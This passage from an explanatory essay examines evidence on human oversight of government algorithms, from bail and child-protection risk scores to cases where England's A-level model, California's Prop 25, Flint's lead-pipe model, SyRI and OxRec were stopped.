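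*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, uses the same trial to compare the decisions of the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. The tool's recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. The tool alone generally did worse than the judge, and so did a language model the researchers tested.

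This is the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result, and it is unclear why. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool for its own courts and updated it as its defendants changed, while Dane County used one designed for courts across the country. The studies also measured success differently, and the Wisconsin trial covers only one county. The benefits office shouldn't assume that either result applies to its model and staff.

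### Wrong scores in child protection

Officials may be better at catching a tool's faults than at improving on its predictions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handle reports of child abuse and neglect see a score that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, and then decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to use wrong inputs and show some wrong scores.

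In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence.

This supports Raz's exception for clear mistakes, because people seem able to notice some errors without redoing all the work. It doesn't show that the staff made the right decisions about children, because the researchers could compare the displayed score only with the corrected one, which was also a prediction.

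In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that staff decisions in the same county produced a smaller gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children than the tool alone would have. The smaller gap is welcome if the tool was recommending unwarranted investigations of Black families, but it could also mean that staff missed children in danger. Together with the findings from Kentucky, the study suggests that human discretion has no fixed effect on racial inequality, so an office has to measure how its own staff's decisions affect it.

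### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People who rely too much on an automated system may overlook a problem because the system didn't raise an alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists call both errors automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

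The same people may also reject good advice. Green reviews experiments in which participants discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. He thinks this is partly because checking a prediction can be harder than making one. An office usually buys a model because it predicts better than the staff, but it still asks them to find the model's mistakes.

A tool's effect on its users therefore depends on whether it is right in a given case. The bias checklist also describes software designed to help pathologists tell two types of liver cancer apart. The pathologists became more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the benefits office's model is right on 90% of claims, officials who always follow it will also be right on 90%, but they will correct none of its errors, which is where the office needs them.

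Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do best where people were already better than the AI, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. So the benefits official could decide more accurately with the model than without it, but still less accurately than the model alone.

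These are averages over many tasks, and participants in experiments often know only what is on their screen. But field evidence is similar. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), describes a pilot in a city inspections department where two algorithms, one much simpler than the other, predicted better than the inspectors. The inspectors overrode them anyway, and their decisions didn't improve. The researchers found no improvement in the department's other objectives either, so pursuing other objectives, which explained the overrides for young defendants in Virginia, doesn't seem to explain the inspectors' overrides.

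People can still do worse with a language model's help than the model does alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Access didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors did with or without it. GPT-4 is an old model, and doctors may have learned to use its successors better. But if models improve faster than people learn when to trust them, bad overrides will do more harm.

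A better model can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, and that the more experienced recruiters drove this effect. The benefits office could help keep its officials careful without buying a worse model by mixing in old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows, as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that security staff check.

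Green mentions another promising method, having people write down a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. The official would talk to the claimant, record whether he believes her and why, and only then look at the score. He couldn't unconsciously adjust his first impression of her to fit the score, although he could still defer to the score afterwards.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

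Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do the oversight these policies assign to them.

He thinks the policies also do harm by making bad systems look safe. In his view, the Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all, instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults. An agency can praise a tool for being more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service did something like this when it advertised its algorithm's precision but called the results a "second opinion".

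Human oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but thinks the people who chose to buy and use the system were more responsible for the arrest.

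Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable in principle. Green thinks this requirement rules out tools such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let the algorithm do most or all of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous public tests. He would leave the decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

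For the cases in between, the agency would have to test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this approval step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

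This would have helped the benefits office a great deal, because the contractor would have had to show that officials could find honest families among the claims the model stopped. The council would have seen that evidence before any family lost its rent money. A council could still approve a useless review because it sounded reassuring, but its members would then find it harder to blame the official.

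Green wants human decision-making to remain the default in uncertain cases, but he doesn't require an agency to prove that its staff decide well enough without an algorithm, even though they can also be biased and careless. If testing an algorithm takes two years, claimants will face the old errors during that time. The agency should at least test its current procedure at the same time.

Green's view of the evidence is also a little too pessimistic. He mentions the Allegheny County staff who caught wrong scores, but treats them as an exception. Their success, and that of the 10% of judges who beat the bail tool, suggests that oversight can work when people have relevant information that the tool lacks, which is a condition an agency can create.

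### Sending uncertain cases to people

An office could let the model decide cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to staff, instead of having an official check every result. Computer scientists call this abstention, because the model gives no answer in the remaining cases. Ferrara lists it among the safeguards that systems need when in use.

Suppose that the model is right on 760 of the 800 claims it is confident about and on 140 of the other 200. That makes 900 correct decisions in 1,000. If officials take over the 200 uncertain claims and get 150 right, the total rises to 910. If they get only 130 right, it falls to 890. In general, when officials take over $m$ claims, the change is:

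$$m(h - a)$$

Here $h$ is the share of those claims that officials get right and $a$ is the share that the model would have got right. Claims that are hard for the model may be just as hard for a person, so the office has to test its staff on the uncertain claims, not on claims in general.

The main attraction is time, since staff with fewer cases could look for new evidence instead of rereading the file.

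But the model's confidence reflects only the facts it has. The claimant's file might closely resemble hundreds of fraudulent ones, and the model could flag her with high confidence because its data don't include the fire. As with Meehl's professor who broke his leg, human review matters most when the model lacks a decisive fact but is too confident to refer the case. Claimants therefore need a way to appeal even confident decisions, and the office should ask them for missing facts before it acts.

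Referral can also create unfairness between groups, as Sargeant and colleagues warned. Officials who never see an ordinary claim may gradually lose their sense of what one looks like. Green cites research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to decline.

### Overriding for reasons other than accuracy

If most officials' overrides make decisions less accurate, accuracy can't justify a general power to override. Officials would need evidence that they do better in a particular type of case, such as when a claimant produces a document the model wasn't given.

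The argument from dignity doesn't depend on officials deciding better than the algorithm. None of these studies measured whether people had a real chance to speak or whether somebody answered to them for the decision, but they do show what harm might come from treating people with this respect. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' discretion led to more missed hearings and arrests, and defendants got very little in return, since most judges had decided before the defendants appeared. A five-minute video call with a judge who has already decided is hard to defend on grounds of either accuracy or dignity.

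Letting officials suspend a decision while the claimant looks for evidence, but not overrule it, should avoid much of this problem, though some honest claimants with no documents would still lose their money.

These studies give some support to the democratic argument, because a council can learn from patterns in overrides what its rules have missed, as long as officials don't make their exceptions privately.

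Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's wrong recommendations more, and others in which people found it harder to spot a model's errors when the model was more transparent. An explanation may therefore do little to improve an official's review. Claimants still need one to contest a decision, and voters need one to judge the system, but the office shouldn't rely on it to prevent errors without testing whether it does.

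The argument for overrides based on human judgement holds mainly for some officials in some conditions. To identify them, the office would need officials to record the reason for each override, whether a new fact, a different view of the risk, or an aim the model doesn't serve. Auditors could check the facts against documents and the views of risk against later investigations, but only the council could decide whether the other aims were acceptable.

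## What happens when voters, governments and courts stop a system

If the benefits office's overrides show that the fraud model serves the wrong aim, the council can withdraw the model rather than just approve exceptions. Every claim will then go through some other procedure, which may be better or worse. Governments, voters and courts have stopped real systems for very different reasons.

| System | Who stopped it, and by what power | Main ground | What people got instead |
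|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grading model, England, August 2020 | The government and its exams regulator, which set the rules for grades | Distress among students and lost public confidence | Teachers' grades, or the model's where those were higher |
| Risk assessment for bail, California, November 2020 | Voters, in a referendum on a state law | Racial profiling, judges' power and the loss of the option of bail | Cash bail, alongside risk scores in many counties |
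| Lead-pipe model, Flint, Michigan, 2018 | The city and its engineering contractor, which ran the digging | Disputed | Digging block by block, then apparently the model again |
| SyRI fraud detection, Netherlands, February 2020 | A court, under a human rights treaty | Too little protection for private life | Fraud checks without SyRI |
| OxRec reoffending scores, Netherlands, February 2026 | The probation services, after an inspectorate criticised them | Wrong scores and a risk of discrimination | Presumably officers' own assessments |

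### Grades without exams

Many English students take A-level exams at 18, and universities choose applicants largely by their grades in these exams. In March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The government wanted students to receive calculated grades instead, with a similar spread to other years. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how Ofqual, England's exams regulator, tried to produce them.

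Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. Ofqual put more trust in the rankings, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. If Ofqual had used only the teachers' grades, the share of A*s, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

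The model predicted how many of each grade a school would get in each subject. It started with the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students. The exam boards then handed out the predicted grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. If the model predicted one A* for a school's 30 physics students, the student ranked second couldn't get one, however good she was. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years too, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical method can predict reliably for such small groups.

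Ofqual tested several models on earlier years' data and chose the most accurate one that didn't systematically affect particular groups of students. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects it tested, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result. But a difference of one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place.

On 13 August students learned their results. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About 65% of students (177,196 of 274,566) had at least one grade lowered and none raised. Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said the approach had caused real anguish and damaged public confidence.

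The final grade was the teacher's for 97.8% of entries. The share of entries graded A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, whereas with the model's grades it would have been 2.4 points higher.

A common complaint was that the model favoured private schools. It raised their share of top grades more than other schools', mainly because they had more small classes, whose generous grades it didn't change. But the gap was even wider after the reversal. In 2019, private schools were 21 percentage points ahead of sixth-form colleges in the share of entries graded A or above. The model would have put them 27 points ahead, and the final grades put them 29 points ahead. The share of entries graded C or above, however, rose about twice as much at further-education colleges as at private schools. Ofqual found no evidence that either the model's grades or the final ones were systematically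 biased against disadvantaged students.

### Cash bail or a risk score

California's legislature voted in 2018 to abolish cash bail, which lets people awaiting trial go home if they pay. LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* reports that, under the replacement, people accused of most misdemeanours would not have been detained or had to pay, while those accused of the most violent crimes would have stayed in jail. For most crimes in between, a judge would have used a computerised risk assessment that ignored how much money the person had.

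The law never took effect, because the bail industry, which makes its money from people who can't pay full bail themselves, forced a referendum on it, Proposition 25. In November 2020, voters repealed the law by 9,358,226 votes (56.4%) to 7,232,380 (43.6%), according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

Few decisions have clearer democratic authority than this vote, but what the voters authorised is much less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020) quotes the leaders of one campaign against the law, who said it would "automate racial profiling" and give "unchecked power to judges". The first objection implies that the score would decide too much, and the second that it would restrain judges too little. Other opponents, according to California Choices' *Proposition 25*, objected to losing the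 option of posting bail.

Suppose 56 of every 100 voters reject such a law, 20 because they distrust the software, 20 because they distrust judges and 16 because they want to keep bail. The law fails, but no single objection has the support of a majority. Legislators who want to try again can't tell from the result whether to remove the risk assessment, limit the judges or give up.

Californians who voted against Prop 25 because they distrusted risk-assessment software didn't get rid of it. VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* points out that numerous California counties already used risk assessments, and repealing the law didn't forbid them. A defendant could still receive a risk score and then stay in jail because he couldn't afford bail.

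Cash bail has its own serious problems. According to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020), the Advancement Project, a civil rights group that supported the law, said many people were in jail before trial only because they couldn't pay. Because the new system never operated, nobody knows whether judges would have used the scores well. The field studies of bail tools give reasons to expect either result.

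### Lead pipes in Flint

Lead from old pipes contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, after the city changed its water supply in 2014. The city then had to find out which homes had lead pipes, but its records were incomplete and inaccurate. According to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*, 10% to 20% of the lines connecting homes to the water main appeared to be lead based on the city's records, while a model built by the university's researchers estimated about 40%.

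The Atlantic's *How Machine Learning Found Flint's Lead Pipes* reports that crews had dug up the pipes at only 36 homes by March 2016, so the researchers had very little data at first. They asked the city to check more homes with water jets, which cost less than a mechanical digger, and used the results to improve the model. The best predictors were a home's age, value and location. In the last few months of 2017, crews following the model found lead at more than 80% of the homes where they dug.

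In 2018 the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme. The Irish Times' *AI at forefront of huge Flint pipe reconstruction effort* says that AECOM stopped using the model and searched block by block. By mid-December, crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567 of them, a rate of 15%, according to figures from The Atlantic quoted in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. At a rate of 80%, they would have needed fewer than 2,000 digs to find that many.

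The comparison exaggerates the model's advantage somewhat. Crews had already visited many of the homes most likely to have lead lines in 2017, so they would probably have found lead less often in 2018 even with the model. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) conclude that machine learning made the programme significantly more efficient, but they helped to build the model. Even so, 15% is a very poor rate in a city where about 40% of the lines were thought to be lead.

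Public pressure is the usual explanation for dropping the model. WaterWorld reports that residents distrusted the model and thought it unfair when they saw crews replace their neighbours' pipes and leave theirs in the ground. Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes* says instead that the reasons remain unknown, and notes that the researchers had offered AECOM their data and help. The city had the power to decide how to search for the pipes, but nobody has established who decided to drop the model or why, so it is difficult to credit residents with the decision.

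Flint's mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted to dig up and check every line in the city. This is a reasonable goal after a public health disaster, because a family may not believe that its pipe is safe until somebody has looked at it. If crews will check every home anyway, digs that find copper aren't wasted, but the order still matters. Suppose 10,000 homes remain, 2,000 of them have lead pipes, and crews can check 1,000 a month. If they dig in random order, a family with a lead pipe waits five months on average. If they use a model and find lead at 80% of the homes they dig, they reach all the lead pipes after 2,500 digs, and the average wait is about five weeks. In both cases, every home is checked within ten months.

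The city could therefore have given residents what they wanted and kept the model. It appears to have returned to the model in early 2019, after outsiders checked the work. A 2017 legal settlement between the city and two advocacy groups had made those checks possible. Michigan Public (2019) reports that the groups asked Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, to analyse the new contractor's results. Not all residents opposed the model. Water Online (2019) quotes Arthur Woodson, who told the city council, "They should've been using the model." He also complained that residents had never been able to speak to AECOM.

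### A court and the SyRI law

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) explains that an agency that received someone's data and score could check their records, visit their home or call them to a hearing to prepare sanctions. Several civil-society organisations, a national council representing benefit claimants and two individuals sued the state.

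The Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the judges accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need" but found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The lack of transparency weighed heavily in their decision. They also said that, without more information, SyRI's targeting of poor neighbourhoods might amount to discrimination.

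The Albanian Constitutional Court dismissed the challenge to the virtual minister Diella without ruling on its merits, but the Dutch court declared the SyRI legislation non-binding. The Dutch government could still investigate fraud by other means or propose a new law with better safeguards.

We can't tell from the ruling how the court would have judged a system that had been proved accurate. The state kept so much about SyRI secret that outsiders couldn't check how well it worked. But whether a system violates the right to private life doesn't depend only on its accuracy. If a system found every cheat in a neighbourhood by reading everyone's letters, honest residents could still object that it had invaded their privacy.

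SyRI also had a stronger democratic basis than the decision to drop Flint's model, because it rested on legislation. The court's power to set that legislation aside came from a treaty the Netherlands had joined, not from what most voters wanted in 2020. Waldron would ask why judges should settle a question about rights on which citizens disagree. But the people most exposed to SyRI lived in a few poor neighbourhoods and could easily have lost a national vote about their own rights. Waldron also worries about votes of that kind.

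### Swapped formulas in Dutch probation

In February 2026, the Dutch probation services stopped using OxRec, software that estimated how likely suspects and convicted people were to reoffend. They had used it since 2018 to advise prosecutors and judges, most recently about 44,000 times a year.

According to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), the justice inspectorate found that the formulas for prisoners and suspects had been swapped and that the calculations used wrong figures. The inspectorate thought that about a quarter of the assessments, or about 11,000 a year, might be wrong. Most of the errors made the risk look too low, especially for drug users and people with severe mental illness. ANP's *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans* adds that important settings came from Swedish prisoner data that was 16 to 24 years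 old.

OxRec was the easiest of the five systems to justify stopping, because anyone who wants accurate decisions should want to stop software that uses the wrong formula. Yet it ran for more than seven years. Probation officers could reject its results, but they heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. Staff in Allegheny County noticed some wrong child-protection scores without being warned about them, but officers who are told that their judgement is worthless have little reason to trust their doubts. The inspectorate didn't examine how many wrong scores officers and judges had followed, so the harm is unknown.

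If the podcast was right, officers will make poor assessments while the software is paused, but if it was wrong, the services had been discouraging their best check on the software's errors. They could find out which is true by comparing officers' past assessments with what happened afterwards, allowing for the fact that some people were in prison and had little chance to reoffend.

### The algorithm or the policy

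One way to tell whether people object to an algorithm or to the policy behind it is to imagine staff carrying out the same policy by hand. In England, the policy was to keep grades in line with earlier years. Teachers had proposed A*s for 13.9% of entries, so bringing the share back to 7.7% by hand would have meant refusing about 45 of every 100 proposed A*s. A committee of experienced examiners might have chosen more sensitively which students to refuse, but it would have disappointed just as many.

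Part of the anger was about the method, though. A student could work hard for two years and then lose a grade because of how older students at her school had done. This is an unusually strong form of the complaint about averages, because she couldn't change those earlier results. Examiners could have avoided this by reading her coursework, while still keeping grades down overall. When the government accepted the teachers' grades, it gave up the policy of keeping grades down along with the method, although most objections to the method didn't require that.

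The complaint about neighbours in Flint would also have arisen without a computer. Any city that can't replace every pipe at once has to make some families wait, and a handwritten list would have annoyed the families at the bottom too. Publishing the order and promising to check every home might have helped more than changing how the city chose where to dig.

The SyRI ruling is the clearest case of a decision against a system's means and not its goal, because the court said so in its reasons. Voters and ministers don't have to give such reasons, so their decisions are harder to learn from.

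In Australia, critics have objected to an algorithm used in aged care. Since November 2025, software has set the level of funding for older people who need help at home, after a professional interviews them. The Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the government removed the assessors' power to change the result so that thousands of people would be treated consistently. Being placed one level too low can cost someone thousands of dollars a year in support.

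The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, said it had introduced the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he wants the law to let assessors override the algorithm when it makes a mistake. A Senate committee has since recommended the same. Neither he nor the committee demanded an end to the algorithm. The government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027.

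Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out that the Ombudsman's office didn't test whether the algorithm gives people the right amount of care. Reviews of individual cases provide some evidence. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, about 59% of those they ruled on. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, so the algorithm's overall error rate could be much lower. But the benefits office should still take the Australian dispute as a warning. If officials can't correct an obvious mistake in one case, the claimant can get it fixed only through a campaign to change the whole system.

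### The people who would have gained

When a public body stops an accurate system, the people it would have helped may not know that they have lost anything. In Flint, families with undiscovered lead pipes didn't know they had a reason to protest against the change, whereas residents whose neighbours got new pipes knew what they were missing.

English students who lost a grade also knew it and had good reason to protest, but the students who lost from the reversal were much harder to identify. Teachers at some schools had graded more cautiously than others, and their students now competed for university places against students with more generous grades. Ofqual had designed the model partly to prevent this. People applying with grades from other years were also at a disadvantage. Before the results came out, *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) had promised schools that the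 adjusted grades would "carry the same currency" as those of past and future students.

The government did protect one group that had gained from the model, by letting students keep the model's grade where it was higher than the teacher's. This affected 15,939 A-level entries. It was easy to do because giving one student an A doesn't prevent another from getting one, although giving one student a university place might. A benefits office with a fixed budget, or a city with a limited number of digging crews, can't let everyone keep the better of two results.

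In California, people in jail because they couldn't afford bail had supporters in the campaign, including the state senator Scott Wiener, who called the result "absolutely devastating". But they were a tiny part of an electorate that cast more than 16 million votes on the measure. A court can give a small group a better hearing, though that doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the SyRI case, the claimants spoke for people the system might flag, while the state argued for the public's interest in preventing fraud. The judges had to answer both in writing, so they couldn't ignore a side just because it was small.

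A council may vote to withdraw its fraud model without hearing from the people this would harm. If manual checks would wrongly stop payments to 30 more honest families a year, none of those families will come to the meeting to object, because nobody knows yet who they will be. Before it votes, the council could test staff and the model on the same past claims to estimate how many honest households each method fails, and what sort. Green's demand for a test before adopting an algorithm makes just as much sense before dropping one.

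Testing takes time, which is a serious drawback if a system is already hurting people. During the test, the benefits office could let the model flag claims but not stop payments. It would lose some money to fraud, but no honest family would lose its rent money because of a score. Flint couldn't safely wait, because families might be drinking contaminated water. It could have tried block-by-block digging in a few neighbourhoods while other crews kept following the model. The city could then have compared the two within weeks, instead of learning about the problem after crews had dug at nearly 9,000 properties without finding lead.
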